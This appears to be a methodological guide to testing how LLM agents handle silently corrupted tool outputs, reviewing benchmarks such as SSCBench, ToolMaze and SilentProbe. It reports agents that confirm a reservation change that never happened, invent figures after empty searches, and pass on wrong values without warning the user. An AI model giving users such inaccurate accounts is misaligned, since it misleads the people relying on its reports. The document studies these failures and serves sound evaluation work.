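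The typical P2 error is therefore about a hundred times larger than the typical P1 error in terms of p, yet mean adoption is only 11 points lower. The sign matters much more. In P1, agents adopted 56.3% of the wrong numbers that kept their sign and 14.7% of those with the sign reversed. The headline figure is the average of the two:

(56.3% + 14.7%) / 2 = 35.5%

A reader who sees only 35.5% would conclude that agents adopt about a third of moderately wrong numbers. In fact they adopt more than half of those with a normal sign. Pooling can also change which model looks worse:

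| Model | Sign kept | Sign reversed | Pooled |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-30B | 88.2% | 16.2% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5.4-nano | 77.1% | 43.8% | 60.4% |
| Gemini-3.7-flash | 16.7% | 0.0% | 8.3% |

GPT-5.4-nano has the highest pooled rate of the three models, but Qwen3-30B is more likely to adopt an error that leaves the sign unchanged. Someone choosing a model to work with sales totals would probably care more about the column for unchanged signs.

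How suspicious a reversed sign looks also depends on the calculation. A logarithm can be negative, but a positive number raised to any real power cannot. GPT-OSS-120B adopted every wrong logarithm in P1, including the half with the sign reversed. Under the same fault rule, it adopted exactly 50.0% of the wrong powers. It would get that figure by accepting every wrong result with a normal sign and rejecting every negative one, though other combinations would also produce it. Every logarithm in the set has a positive answer, so the agent could have rejected the negative ones too, but only by working out the sign from the two inputs.

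Even among errors that kept their sign, adoption was 20.5% for addition and 64.4% for multiplication. The error sizes came from the same distribution, so size probably doesn't explain the difference. The models can probably do the additions more easily themselves. How plausible a wrong result of 495,000 looks therefore depends partly on whether the agent can work out the correct answer, 450,000.

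When a fault scales every printed number, how plausible it looks depends on what the agent prints. Suppose the agent prints the revenue of East and North and the difference between them. With r = 1.1, it reads 495,000, 462,000 and 33,000, and the subtraction still works. If it also prints the number of stores, it reads 4.4, which is obviously wrong. Altering only the target number would avoid the 4.4 but could break the subtraction. With either method, the log should include the full printed output so that someone can check how the fault looked.

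### Faults that are silent but absurd

The code-executor results suggest that agents often reject clearly impossible numbers, but two benchmarks show that agents can still do badly when a silent fault is absurd.

Zhu, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *When Tools Fail*, present ToolMaze, a benchmark of 400 tasks built on 270 simulated tools. Their example of a silent fault is a negative stock count, which a shop's system might return when its inventory updates late. They compare silent faults with explicit errors such as "404", and faults on the first call only with faults on every call. (They label these four combinations P1 to P4, which have nothing to do with Yang and colleagues' tiers.)

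Zhu and colleagues mainly measure recovery. An agent recovers from a temporary fault by calling the tool again, and from a permanent one by finding another tool or, if none exists, by stopping. The table shows average recovery for nine models whose prompts included a warning that tools might fail. The silent rates follow from the explicit rates and the gaps that Zhu and colleagues report.

| Duration of the fault | Explicit error | Silent fault | Gap |
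|---|---|---|---|
| First call only | 81.4% | 27.7% | 53.8 points |
| Every call | 38.1% | 17.6% | 20.5 points |

The average gap is about 37 points. It is smaller for permanent faults because agents also recover poorly from permanent explicit errors, which leaves less room for a further drop. The gap for temporary faults is more striking because repeating the call once would have returned the correct value. Without the warning in the prompt, Claude Sonnet 4.6 completed 77.0% of tasks in clean runs, 49.0% with a temporary explicit error and 5.75% with a temporary silent one.

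The clean runs may have had problems too. *Invariant-Aware Harness Enforcement to Protect LLM Agents from Silent API Failures* (2026), which reuses ToolMaze, describes a flaw in the program that runs its agents. When a model wrote several tool calls in one reply, the program ran only the first but kept all of them in the history, so the model later treated the skipped calls as if they had run. This accidental silent fault could affect both clean and faulted runs.

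*PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) uses a more obviously absurd fault. Its agents solve 327 retail tasks by searching among 1,665 tools, and the benchmark replaces some of the tools they need. One kind of replacement returns an error message. Another does a related but different job, such as looking up an order's status instead of its refund status. A third silently returns a useless value, such as "tuna" for the status of a refund, which is valid text but the wrong type of answer, like "11" for a chancellor.

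Liu and colleagues replaced the same tools each time and varied only how the replacements behaved, so the three kinds of failure are directly comparable. Silent failures led to the lowest accuracy in all four models they compared. The benchmark also rejects any call that uses a value from an unreliable tool, so the rejection rate measures how often agents try to pass such values on. It was 11.99% of calls with silent failures, 9.67% with explicit errors and 9.89% with the related tools. The difference is only about two points, so most of the harm to accuracy may come from agents failing to find another route to the answer.

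Neither benchmark measures adoption. An agent might recognise "tuna" as nonsense, search for another tool and still fail the task because it finds no alternative. These results therefore do not contradict Yang and colleagues' finding that agents seldom adopt answers of the wrong type. Both benchmarks also compare absurd silent faults with other failures, but not with plausible values in the same task. To make that comparison, an experimenter could run the store task three times, returning 459,000, "tuna" or an error message for East's revenue, keep the ledger open each time, and record adoption and recovery separately.

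### Testing the look of a fault

The experimenter can test whether a tier's label is accurate before any agent sees it. The simplest method is to have people score how likely a working tool would be to produce each return. Each rater sees clean and altered returns in random order, without knowing which is which. The clean returns are necessary because real data can look strange too; for example, a shop that closed for repairs might really have had no sales in March.

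Suppose the average plausibility score out of five is 4.2 for clean returns, 4.1 for small offsets and 2.3 for sign flips. The offsets could reasonably form a "plausible" tier, with the sign flips in a separate one. Raters should see the same surrounding text as the agent. They should also include a language model that isn't being tested, because a value that looks odd to a person may not look odd to a model.

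Yang and colleagues did some of this by reviewing all the sub-agent summaries themselves and having a language model check the invented names. They report no blind ratings, so their tiers are based on how they built the faults. Blind ratings would be worth adding in future experiments.

Clues other than the size of the value can also reveal that a return was altered. For example, dividing 450,000 by 1.1 gives 409,090.909…, which stands out in a column of whole numbers. To find such clues, the experimenter can show a rater the clean and altered returns side by side and ask which one is altered. The rater should not see the task or the source data, because they could then identify the altered return by working out the correct answer.

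A rater who guesses will be right about half the time. With 40 pairs, that rater will get between 14 and 26 right in about 96% of tests. If a rater gets 34 right, the experimenter should ask what gave the faults away, fix it, and try again with a new rater. Faults are easier to spot in this test than they are for the agent, which never sees the two versions together. The test is a recommendation, mainly for faults that are supposed to look normal.

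Comparing operators fairly requires errors of matched size, but size can mean either the magnitude of the wrong value or its distance from the correct one. Changing 450,000 to −450,000 keeps the magnitude but moves the value by 900,000. A positive value equally far from the truth would be 1,350,000, three times the correct revenue. No positive wrong value matches the sign flip on both measures, so the experimenter has to choose one and report it. Yang and colleagues matched the magnitude. They drew error sizes independently of sign and direction, and spread the four combinations of sign and direction evenly within each type of calculation. However, each problem appears with only one combination. Running all four versions of every problem would remove chance differences between problems but require four times as many runs.

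Finally, a language model that inserts a wrong value may also change the rest of the text, for example by making the writing smoother or removing a detail that the agent would have used. To isolate this effect, the experimenter can add harmless rewrites, in which the same model edits the return in the same way but leaves the correct value in place. In an invented example, agents warn the user in 2% of runs with original returns, 12% with harmless rewrites and 20% with rewrites that contain a fault. The fault itself accounts for only 8 of the 18 extra percentage points, but without the harmless rewrites, the experimenter would attribute all 18 to it.

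For the sub-agent, Yang and colleagues had one model draft both the clean and the corrupted summaries, which removes much of the difference in style. Each corrupted summary had to contain a single edit, run to five sentences and keep at least 85% of the original's content words in P1 and 92% in P2. For web search, they describe the correct answer as the editing target in the clean condition but do not say whether the editor actually rewrote the clean results. A new experiment should include and report a harmless rewrite of the clean results.

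### Do the faults resemble real ones?

Raters can judge whether a value looks believable, but only records of real failures can show whether tools produce it. In *SilentProbe*, Li, Guo and colleagues (2026) collected such failures from commercial APIs, the interfaces programs use to request data from a company's service. In one example, they searched a database of people four times for vice presidents at companies with 51 to 200 employees. The database expects the job level as "vp" and the company size as "51,200".

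| Job level sent | Company size sent | Number of results |
|---|---|---|
| vp | 51,200 | 28,417 |
| vice_president | 51,200 | 0 |
| vp | 51-200 | 160,884 |
| vp | Nothing | 160,884 |

All four calls returned a success status. The service found nobody when the request used "vice_president". When the company size contained a hyphen, the service ignored the size and returned the same number of people as a search without one.

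The ignored filter shows why realistic and plausible are different things. The count of 160,884 is 5.7 times too high, which would put it in Yang and colleagues' P2 tier for the code executor, but it looks normal to an agent that has no estimate of how many vice presidents to expect. In the store example, the equivalent would be a tool that can't parse "Mar", ignores the month and returns East's revenue for the whole year. By contrast, Zhu and colleagues' negative stock count looks impossible but has an ordinary cause.

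Li and colleagues found these failures by comparing three calls: one without the filter, one with a valid value and one with a slightly altered value. If the altered value returns the same result as no filter, the service ignored it. If it returns nothing while the valid value returns matches, the service did not recognize it. They chose alterations that a language model might plausibly write, such as "VP" or "vice_president" for "vp", and scored 219 of them across 27 vendors.

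Whether a faulty request failed silently depended on how the documentation stated the permitted values. None of 111 faulty requests failed silently when the documentation listed the values in a form that software can check, but 44 of 61 did when it described them only in a sentence for human readers. In a separate audit of 721,320 parameters in public API documents, only 15.2% had any rule that software could check. The rest could allow silent failures, but this figure doesn't show how often they happen.

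Some caution is necessary with the 111. Li and colleagues reached the vendors through Monid, an intermediary service they are affiliated with, and Monid's checks caught 110 of the faulty requests before they reached a vendor. An agent that calls the vendor directly might get a silent failure instead. The sample also covers only read-only services that cost at most two cents per call. Most importantly, the method detects misunderstood requests, but if a tool understands the request and miscalculates 450,000 as 459,000, all three calls can look normal. The study therefore can't show whether small numerical errors are rare.

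A realistic fault can lead agents to absurd conclusions. Li and colleagues gave 12 models ordinary questions, such as how many people work in engineering roles at US companies. The service accepted 18 department names, but its documentation mentioned only one as an example. In 41% of the 94 conversations that ended with no results, agents told the user that no such people existed, and in 12% they invented a figure. Agents tried a different search term in 11 of the 94 conversations, but none of those attempts found the missing records.

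An experiment could inject both failures by removing a filter that the agent asked for or by returning an empty list for a query that has matches. Li and colleagues say that AgentNoiseBench, another benchmark of unreliable tools, has no category for ignored filters. They also warn that simulated tools may never show such behaviour on their own, because a simulator follows the documentation, and ignoring part of a request is never documented. ToolMaze and PlanBench-XL use simulated tools, so their designers have to add these faults deliberately.

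Software engineers face the same problem in mutation testing, where they make small deliberate changes to a program to see whether its tests catch them. These artificial bugs are useful if the tests that catch them also catch real bugs, even if the two don't look exactly alike. An experimenter can check silent faults the same way by saving wrong returns from a live tool and replaying them to the agents alongside the injected faults. If the models that resist the injected faults also resist the recorded ones, the injected set is a reasonable substitute for the recorded set when choosing between those models. If the models rank differently on the two sets, the experimenter should report the sets separately and look for the property that differs, such as the size of the error or whether the result is empty.

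## Delivering the fault and controlling what the agent can check

A wrong value tests an agent only if the agent receives it. The result is also hard to interpret unless the experimenter knows whether the agent could have found the right value and whether it did so in time. Whether the agent receives the wrong value and whether it finds the right one depend partly on the tool calls it chooses to make. The experimenter controls the rest through the program that delivers the fault and the tools, data and instructions given to the agent.

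### The injection layer

The proxy that edits a tool's output is also called an injection layer. In the store experiment, it would work like this:

1. The agent asks the revenue tool for the March figures. The layer checks whether the call is eligible, meaning that its return should contain the target value. It passes all other calls through unchanged.
2. The layer runs the real tool with the agent's own inputs and saves the return, in which East has 450,000.
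3. It applies the fault operator to a copy. If the target is missing, or if two numbers could be the target, it sends the original and records that no fault fired.
4. It compares the two versions to confirm that East now has 459,000 and that nothing else has changed.
5. It adds the altered copy to the agent's context and logs both versions with the step number.
6. After the run, a script confirms that 459,000 appears in the text the model read and that the sales database is intact.

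Tao and Yin added a rule like the one in step 3 when they repaired their own layer, so a failed edit no longer uses up the run's only fault. Step 6 is necessary because the software around the model may shorten a long return and cut out the altered figure.

The layer also has to act before the agent finishes. Tao and Yin left one data-analysis framework, PandasAI, out of their comparisons because the code connecting it to the benchmark changed the agent's final answer instead of a tool return. The agent never saw the change, so it could not question it.

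After a false report of success, the agent may repeat the request. If the second attempt went through, it would make the false confirmation true. To prevent this, *SSCBench*, which uses this fault on airline reservations, matches repeated attempts by reservation, flight changes, cabin and payment method.

### Live tools or recorded returns

Live interception runs the real tool every time, so the agent gets a sensible return whatever it asks, but the tool's data may change between the clean and faulted runs. AgentCheck uses record and replay, in which the experimenter saves a tool's returns once and serves them again in later runs, with or without a fault. Replay keeps the data constant, costs little and cannot damage a live system.

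During replay, an agent may make a call that nobody recorded. If the recording contains only the revenue table, an agent that tries to open the ledger has nothing to read. An error message would be a loud fault, and the agent would not see the evidence against 459,000, so a missing recording could raise the acceptance rate. The experimenter can avoid this by recording the likely checks in advance, or by replaying only the faulty return and leaving the other tools live.

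In some of their search experiments, Yang and colleagues handled unrecorded calls by returning the results of the saved query with the most similar wording. This keeps the run going, but an agent that rewords its query to find a different source may get the same pages again.

### When the fault fires

Kraishan injects one fault per run, on the first eligible call at or after step ⌊T/2⌋, which is half the number of messages the user sends during the task, rounded down. In a task with five user messages, the fault can occur from the second tool call onwards.

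This rule put the faults before the middle of the task, because agents often make several calls per message. The median fault fired at step 3, and 42.1% fired at step 1 or 2, while the reference solutions had a median of seven calls. An experimenter who wants a fault halfway through should count the calls in clean runs instead.

Timing can also differ between the faults in a comparison. Kraishan's silent corruptions and timeouts fired at a median of step 2, but faults that removed a tool or renamed one of its parameters fired at a median of step 5, because they could fire only when the agent called that tool. This makes corruptions and timeouts the fairer pair to compare. A late fault leaves the agent fewer calls for checking, especially if the run has a limit. Kraishan limited each run to 15 tool calls, and 27% of the runs reached that limit.

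The table shows how often faults reached the agent in two studies. Tao and Yin's figures are for GPT-5.4-mini on 118 tasks, in three software frameworks for running agents.

| Study | Fault or framework | Runs with delivery |
|---|---|---|
| Kraishan | Timeout | 99% |
| Kraishan | Silent corruption | 97% |
| Kraishan | Renamed parameter | 74% |
| Kraishan | Missing tool | 71% |
| Tao and Yin | LangGraph | 86% |
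| Tao and Yin | AutoGen | 86% |
| Tao and Yin | smolagents | 74% |

Kraishan's silent corruption could affect almost any tool return, so it nearly always fired, but it sometimes could change a value that had little to do with the task. The two faults that fired least often had to hit a particular tool. Kraishan chose that tool from the reference solution, but agents still skipped it in more than a quarter of runs. Kraishan excluded the 226 runs in which a fault never fired.

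Delivery also varies with the kind of task. When Tao and Yin ran Claude Haiku 4.5, the fault reached the model in 40 of 58 numerical tasks but in 59 of 60 tasks with altered labels or meanings. If an experimenter ignored delivery, the agent would look more resistant to numerical faults partly because it received fewer of them.

Designs with two faults lose even more runs. Yang and colleagues gave agents tasks that required a fact and then a calculation, and corrupted both tools. One model, GPT-OSS-20B, received both wrong returns in only 10 of 54 runs with one pair of tools and 11 of 54 with the other.

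A self-test can find problems in the layer before any of this happens. Kraishan's test confirms on every task that a clean run never triggers a fault and that each fault fires exactly once, no earlier than its target step. A script that always makes the eligible call is enough for such a test, but it doesn't show how often a real agent will make that call, so a small pilot is also useful. If the pilot delivers the fault in 70% of runs, an experimenter who wants 100 runs with the fault delivered should plan for about 143 runs in total (100 / 0.7).

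### One-shot and repeated faults

Calling a tool again is a useful check only if the fault does not repeat. A one-shot fault alters a single return, so an agent that reads 459,000 from the revenue tool will get the correct figure, 450,000, on a second call. A repeated fault keeps altering the figure, so the second call also returns 459,000.

Tao and Yin show how much this can matter. They gave Claude Haiku 4.5 the same 118 tasks under four procedures, with a one-shot fault:

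| Procedure | Correct answers |
|---|---|
| One attempt | 89% |
| Two separate attempts, keeping the second answer | 100% |
| A second attempt told to verify the first answer | 90% |
| The same, with a general checklist in both attempts | 97% |

The plain second attempt did best even though nobody asked the agent to check anything. The fault could fire only once across both attempts, so any calls after it fired returned correct data. Without the plain second attempt for comparison, an experimenter might have credited the checklist with the whole rise from 89% to 97%.

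Tao and Yin then directly controlled the evidence the agent received. For 24 tasks on public data, they saved a run in which the agent had adopted a wrong value, and continued from it twice with a request to review the answer. The agent got 47 of 48 reviews right when the new tool return was correct, and none right when it repeated the error. Fresh attempts without the saved run scored 48 of 48 with the correct return and 0 of 48 with the wrong one.

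They also tested repeated faults, altering each eligible return with a probability of 25%, 50%, 75% or 100%. In 101 of 1,572 runs, the agent made a relevant check after the fault and still adopted the wrong answer. These runs are little evidence that the agents ignored correct data, because in 78 of them every relevant check also returned corrupted data. The other 23 included at least one unaltered check, but a program found a clear match to the correct answer in only one of those runs.

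A repeated fault can also block a correction that the experimenter meant to allow. In Tao and Yin's audit, the script could use the raw data to correct a one-shot fault in all 11 usable tasks with several tables. It could correct a fault that always fired in only two of them, because the layer had also altered the returned raw data.

For the store task, a sensible default is to have the revenue tool return 459,000 on every call and to leave the ledger unaltered. This resembles a bug or a stale saved value, which would probably persist on a second call. It also distinguishes an agent that calls the tool again from one that looks for a different source. A fault that occurs only once would suit a study of brief glitches.

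### Why clean runs need repeating

Kraishan measured recovery by comparing the state of the simulated environment at the end of a faulted run with the state after a clean run of the same model and task:

A = matching fields / all fields in the clean run's final state

A run counts as recovered only if every field matches (A = 1). After a silent corruption, 60.4% of runs met this standard. The other 39.6% can't all be attributed to the fault, because two clean runs of the same model and task matched only 63.3% of the time. The 2.9-point difference is within the normal variation between runs.

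Timeouts and renamed parameters also stayed within that variation, at 59.6% and 59.2%. Only the missing tool clearly reduced agreement, to 39.9%. The baseline ranged from 84.4% for Claude Haiku 4.5 without extended reasoning to 41.7% for three other models. An experimenter comparing models therefore needs repeated clean runs for each one.

These figures cover only the environment, so they do not show that silent corruption is harmless. An agent that reads 459,000 and reports a lead of 39,000 gives the manager a wrong answer but changes nothing in the store's database, so the final state can still match the clean run perfectly. The same comparison should therefore cover the agent's answers. Measuring agreement takes at least two clean runs per task, and using as many clean runs as faulted ones makes the two rates about equally precise.

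### Four faults and the evidence against them

An open ledger lets the agent discover the error, but the agent may never look at the ledger, or may look only after answering. SSCBench separately records whether the agent can look, whether it does, and whether it does so before answering. It uses τ-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks for a shop and an airline, and has 30 cases for each of four fault operators.

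| Operator | What it does | What can contradict it | Where the agent finds it |
|---|---|---|---|
| ReturnDate | Moves the return date of a trip earlier | The outbound date, because a traveller cannot return before leaving | In the same tool return |
| PaySource | Changes the category of a payment method | The payment's identifier, if the agent knows how identifiers relate to categories | In the same tool return |
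| ItemOption | Gives an ordered item a different option | The product record, once the agent knows which variant the customer ordered | In another record |
| WriteEffect | Blocks a change to a reservation and reports success | The unchanged reservation | In a later call |

Related information does not always contradict a fault. A product record may list every colour in which a shop sells a lamp, but that doesn't establish which colour a customer ordered. *SSCBench* sets five conditions that evidence has to meet. Here they are with the store example:

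| Condition | Requirement | What would fail |
|---|---|---|
| Authority | The source is at least as authoritative on the fact as the faulty return | An employee's rough estimate of East's revenue |
| Entity | The evidence concerns the same thing | North's ledger |
| Scope | It concerns the same period, state or request | East's ledger for February |
| Independence | The fault has not altered the underlying information to agree with it | A second call that returns 459,000 again |
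| Sufficiency | With what the agent already knows about the task and tools, it is enough to contradict the value | A single sale from March |

East's complete March ledger meets all five. Evidence can be independent even if it arrives in the same return as the fault, as the outbound date does. But neither the agent's own guesses nor anything that only the experimenter knows counts.

### Testing whether the agent could know in time

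Before admitting a case, SSCBench requires proof that an agent could see the evidence before using the faulty value. The condition is:

there is a ρ such that T_E(h‖ρ) < T_S(h‖ρ) < ∞

Here h is everything the agent has seen up to and including the fault, ρ is a possible continuation of the run, and h‖ρ is h followed by ρ. T_E is the step at which the contradicting evidence is complete. T_S is the first step after the fault at which the agent uses the affected fact, rightly or wrongly, in a message or an action.

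The experimenter has to find at least one way for the agent to learn the truth before it reports. In the store example, the agent could read 459,000, open the ledger, add up East's sales and only then report the lead. The continuation has to use the agent's normal tools and permissions, with the fault still in place. A clean run cannot serve as proof because it contains no false value to contradict. If nobody finds a suitable continuation, the case stays out of the benchmark, though one may still exist.

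The test covers only what could happen, so each run also needs a label for when the evidence arrived. The evidence is early ("pre" in SSCBench) if it arrives before the agent first uses the fact, late if it arrives afterwards, and absent if it never arrives. An agent that reports the 39,000 lead and then opens the ledger has late evidence. A run in which the agent never uses the fact gets none of these labels.

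The same case can produce different labels when the experimenter repeats it. Three of the five models in the study ran each case up to three times, and the label changed between repetitions in 11 of 89 case-model pairs, so the experimenter has to read the label from each run's log.

### What the SSCBench counts support

Each model attempted a faulted case only after solving the clean version, which gave 1,191 faulted runs in total. The main results use one run per case and model. In ReturnDate and PaySource, the evidence always came early because it arrived with the fault. Agents still adopted the impossible return date in all 149 runs and the wrong payment category in 89 of 150, so early evidence does little if the agent has no reason to compare the two fields.

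With ItemOption, agents adopted the fault in 15 of 25 runs with early evidence and 32 of 33 with late evidence. These counts leave out a few cases that served only as controls.

The false confirmations in WriteEffect are the clearest example of how an overall rate can mislead. The table groups the 141 runs by when the agent saw that the reservation had not changed. Each row's total is calculated from SSCBench's rates for individual models.

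| Evidence | Runs | Adopted the false success |
|---|---|---|
| Early | 57 | 17 |
| Late | 27 | 27 |
| Absent | 57 | 57 |
| All | 141 | 101 |

The false confirmation affected what agents said or did in 101 of 141 runs (72%), but this figure does not measure how often agents ignored evidence. The evidence eventually appeared in only 44 of those 101 runs, and in 27 of the 44 the agent had already relied on the false success. Only the first row shows what agents did after seeing the evidence, where they adopted the fault in 17 of 57 runs (30%).

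The 57 runs without evidence support a different criticism, which is that the agents missed an available check. Every case had a way to discover the truth in time. The count doesn't measure how these agents would have treated the evidence if they had read it.

The table also doesn't show that late evidence causes adoption. An agent that tells the customer about the change before reading the reservation has only the false confirmation to go on, so the adoption rate in the late and absent rows is almost bound to be near 100%. SSCBench calls its comparisons between these groups descriptive, not causal.

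DeepSeek-V4-Pro and GPT-5.6-Terra adopted the false success in every run, but DeepSeek-V4-Pro never saw the unchanged reservation in its 30 runs, and GPT-5.6-Terra saw it early in only two of 25. These results mostly show that the models did not check in time, and they are weak evidence of how either model handles a contradiction. GPT-5.6-Luna saw the unchanged reservation early in all 29 of its runs and adopted the false success once, which is good evidence of how it handles a contradiction.

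By the end of the runs, 26 of the 27 agents with late evidence no longer stood by the false success, while 14 of the 17 that had seen the evidence early and adopted the fault anyway still stood by it. A late correction may help the customer, but it cannot undo anything the customer did in the meantime.

A small change to the interface was enough to move the overall rate. In 115 pairs of runs with four models, SSCBench removed a cue to read the reservation again and kept the fault the same:

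| Result | With the cue | Without it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent read the reservation again | 61 | 18 |
| Evidence arrived early | 54 | 0 |
| Agent adopted the false success | 76 | 115 |

Adoption rose from 66% to 100%. Experimenters should therefore publish the tool descriptions and confirmation messages along with the fault, since a phrase that prompts agents to recheck the record can matter as much as the wrong value. The missing evidence may not explain the whole increase, because the cue may also have made agents more suspicious.

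Another control changed the record to agree with the false confirmation. Adoption rose from 47 of the 56 runs in that comparison to all 56. This suggests that the agents that resisted the fault in the original version were relying on the record.

### Instructions to check

The agent's instructions can encourage checking too, but published results differ on how much this helps. Sun and colleagues found that a short disclaimer in the prompt helped models detect silent errors. Kraishan added a one-line instruction to check briefly, after every tool call, whether the result was as expected. Detection of silent corruption went from 60.6% to 59.6%, so the instruction had no measurable benefit.

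Kraishan suggests that the difference may come from the task. Sun and colleagues' models judged a single output on request, whereas Kraishan's agents had to notice a problem while carrying out a longer plan. The wording may also matter, since a disclaimer includes a warning that a tool can be wrong, while a request to check gives no indication of what to look for. In the standard prompt, Kraishan also told every agent to keep working toward the goal if a tool behaved unexpectedly, so even the group without the extra line had a hint that tools might malfunction. The test covered only two versions of one Claude model.

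Yang and colleagues tried three more specific instructions on six models. COMPARE told the model to compare the return with its own knowledge and the limits of the task. VERIFY told it to use a tool again if the return conflicted with either. DISCLOSE told it to report conflicting claims and explain its choice. The table shows average adoption of plausible faults.

| Instruction | Web search | Sub-agent | Code executor |
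|---|---|---|---|
| None | 75.4% | 39.0% | 40.2% |
| COMPARE | 67.6% | 29.3% | 31.2% |
| VERIFY | 70.0% | 35.2% | 30.4% |
| DISCLOSE | 72.0% | 38.0% | 38.6% |

COMPARE had the lowest adoption for two of the tools, but it also reduced accuracy when those tools returned correct results, from 94.2% to 90.9% in search and from 68.1% to 63.7% with the sub-agent. VERIFY left accuracy about the same or slightly better. A drop in accuracy like COMPARE's shows up only in clean runs, so the experimenter should test each instruction in those runs too.

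The search version of VERIFY was much more precise than Kraishan's line. The model had to run one substantially different query to find independent evidence, and could not repeat the original. But this applied only when the model noticed a conflict, and an agent with no knowledge of the subject could not notice one.

On average, VERIFY worked best with the code executor, even though the fault altered every successful output. Running the same program again would not have revealed the error, but running a calculation with an obvious answer might have. The effect varied widely between models, with adoption falling by 29 points for GPT-5.4-nano and not at all for Gemma-4-31B.

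An instruction can also change the questions on which the agent receives the fault. On the 316 search questions where GPT-5.4-mini received the wrong answer under both prompts, its adoption rate was about 3 points lower with COMPARE (67.1%) than with the original prompt (70.2%). The overall rate fell by about 16 points, from 72.0% to 56.1%, mostly because the model received the wrong answer on 85 more questions that had not delivered it under the original prompt, and adopted only 13 of those answers.

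Text inside a tool return can also act as an instruction. Yang and colleagues attached reliability labels to corrupted search results and told six models to consider the labels. Adoption was 70.3% with the label "low" and 74.9% with "high". With the labels alone, none of the average differences was statistically significant.

The main experiment should use the prompt the agent would have in normal work, and the report should print it in full. An instruction to check results belongs in a separate condition with the same tasks and faults. The experimenter should also look for hints in the standard prompt, such as a general warning that tools are unreliable.

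### Tool returns and user messages

Yang and colleagues also varied whether the wrong information reached the model through a tool call, in a message from the user, or as a passage under the heading "Context". The table shows average adoption across six models.

| Information | Tool call | User | Context heading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Web search results | 75.4% | 77.4% | 82.7% |
| Sub-agent summaries | 39.0% | 36.7% | 37.4% |
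| Code output | 40.2% | 1.8% | 3.8% |

Yang and colleagues caution that the tool and user conditions differed in tool access and interaction structure as well as in presentation, so the drop from 40.2% to 1.8% may not be strong evidence that models trust a code executor far more than a user. In the tool condition, the agent wrote a program, ran it and could run another. In the user condition, the model had no tool, and the prompt stated the number.

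Their results for correct outputs suggest another explanation. Accuracy was about 3 points lower when the user supplied the correct number than when the executor returned it. If the models had copied the user's number, they would have made almost no mistakes. They probably did at least some of the arithmetic themselves, which would also have protected them from wrong numbers. Models can't as easily replace search results and summaries with their own work, and there the difference between the tool and the user was only about 2 points.

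A fairer test of the channel's effect would give the agent the same tools and the same recorded history in both conditions. In one, the revenue tool returns a table showing 459,000 for East. In the other, the manager pastes an identical table at the same point in the conversation. The agent then continues from there, and can check the ledger in both conditions.

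## Sorting responses into four categories

Choosing one of the four labels takes two judgments, one about the answer and one about the warning. If coders make both at once, one may label a reply such as "39,000, but please check" as acceptance and another may label it as doubt, even though both read it the same way. It is easier to record the two judgments separately and then use fixed rules to assign the label.

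### Two facts about each run

Coders can label almost every response by checking which value the agent used (the faulty one, the correct one, another wrong one or none) and whether it told the user that the tool's output might be wrong.

| Value the agent used | No doubt expressed to the user | Doubt expressed to the user |
|---|---|---|
| Faulty | Silent acceptance | Flagged doubt |
| Correct | Silent correction | Flagged doubt |
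| Another wrong value | Other | Flagged doubt |
| None | Other | Refusal |

Coders label a run "other" if it fits none of the four categories, such as when the agent makes an unrelated mistake or runs out of steps. Without this label, they would have to count some ordinary errors as acceptance.

To record the value, the coder needs a list of possible answers, which the experimenter prepares in advance. In the store task, 30,000 is correct and 39,000 is faulty. If the agent subtracts South by mistake, 149,000 is also faulty, and 140,000 is another wrong value. If the fault alters several numbers, all of them belong on the list. Yang and colleagues use a code-executor fault that scales everything the program prints, and they count an answer as adoption if it matches any corrupted number from the run.

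The coder also has to find the answer within the reply. Searching for "459,000" would not work, because the number also appears in "the tool's figure of 459,000 is wrong". Yang and colleagues ask the agent to end with a line marked as its final answer. Under their rubric for web search, the judge considers only the value on that line that directly answers the question. The judge decides only which value on the list the agent gave, not what is true in the world.

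The same rubric is a good starting point for the second fact. A reply contains a warning if it says that the search results, or the value in them, are wrong, inconsistent or unverified, or that they conflict with what the model believes. Naming the source doesn't count, and neither does "as of the latest data" or "approximately". The sub-agent version also requires the doubt to concern the right item. A caveat about one document doesn't count for another, but one that plainly covers all of them counts for each. By the same rule, "North's figure looks odd" would not count as a warning about East's.

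### The rules in order

1. Confirm from the log that the altered return reached the agent. If it did not, the run gets no label.
2. Record the value in the agent's final answer. If the agent took an action that relied on the faulty value and affected anyone or anything outside its own notes, record "faulty", whatever the final answer says.
3. Record whether the text that the user sees expresses doubt about the altered return.
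4. If it does, and the agent declines to answer or proceed for that reason, the label is refusal.
5. If it does, and the agent does not decline, the label is flagged doubt.
6. If it expresses no doubt, a faulty value means silent acceptance and a correct value means silent correction.
7. Any other run is "other".

The experimenter should keep the value next to the label, because flagged doubt counts as an adoption only when the value is faulty.

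Some replies give both numbers without choosing one. Yang and colleagues label these replies "blend" and do not count them as adoption. Under the rules above, the coder records "none" for the value. If the reply explains that the tool and the ledger disagree, the coder classifies it as flagged doubt under rule 5, because the agent has given the manager an answer of sorts. If it says only "30,000 or 39,000", without an explanation, the coder classifies it as "other".

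### Six invented runs

In each of these runs, the revenue tool returns 459,000 for East on every call, and the ledger is open. In run E, the manager has also asked the agent to email the lead to head office.

| Run | What the log shows | Reply to the manager | Value | Doubt | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | Reads 459,000 and subtracts | "East was 39,000 ahead of North, but the tool's figure for East looks too high. Please check it." | Faulty | Yes | Flagged doubt |
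| B | Reads 459,000, questions it in its reasoning, calls the tool again and gets 459,000 | "East was 39,000 ahead of North." | Faulty | No | Silent acceptance |
| C | Reads 459,000 and subtracts | "Based on the available data, East was approximately 39,000 ahead." | Faulty | No | Silent acceptance |
| D | Reads 459,000, opens the ledger and gets 450,000 | "East was 30,000 ahead of North." | Correct | No | Silent correction |
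| E | Reads 459,000, emails a lead of 39,000 to head office, then opens the ledger and gets 450,000 | "East was 30,000 ahead of North." | Faulty | No | Silent acceptance |
| F | Reads 459,000 and stops | "I'm not allowed to share revenue figures." | None | No | Other |

Run A gives the faulty answer with a warning, so it also counts as an adoption. The warning can come before or after the number, as long as the manager sees it.

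The coder can record run B's unspoken doubt in a third field, for doubt in the reasoning. Neither that field nor the repeated call affects the label. Yang and colleagues found that nearly every model made more calls when the code executor returned corrupted numbers than when it returned correct ones. This suggests that the models sometimes detected a problem, but a coder can't infer from it why a particular agent called a tool again.

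A useful test for borderline wording is whether it would fit just as well in a reply about correct data. The hedge in run C would, so it fails. The experimenter can apply the test by looking for the same phrase in the agent's clean runs. "About 39,000, assuming the data is right" also fails, because it doesn't refer to anything specific to this return. Tao and Yin are similarly strict, and count a remark that a result "may need verification" as neither detection nor a check.

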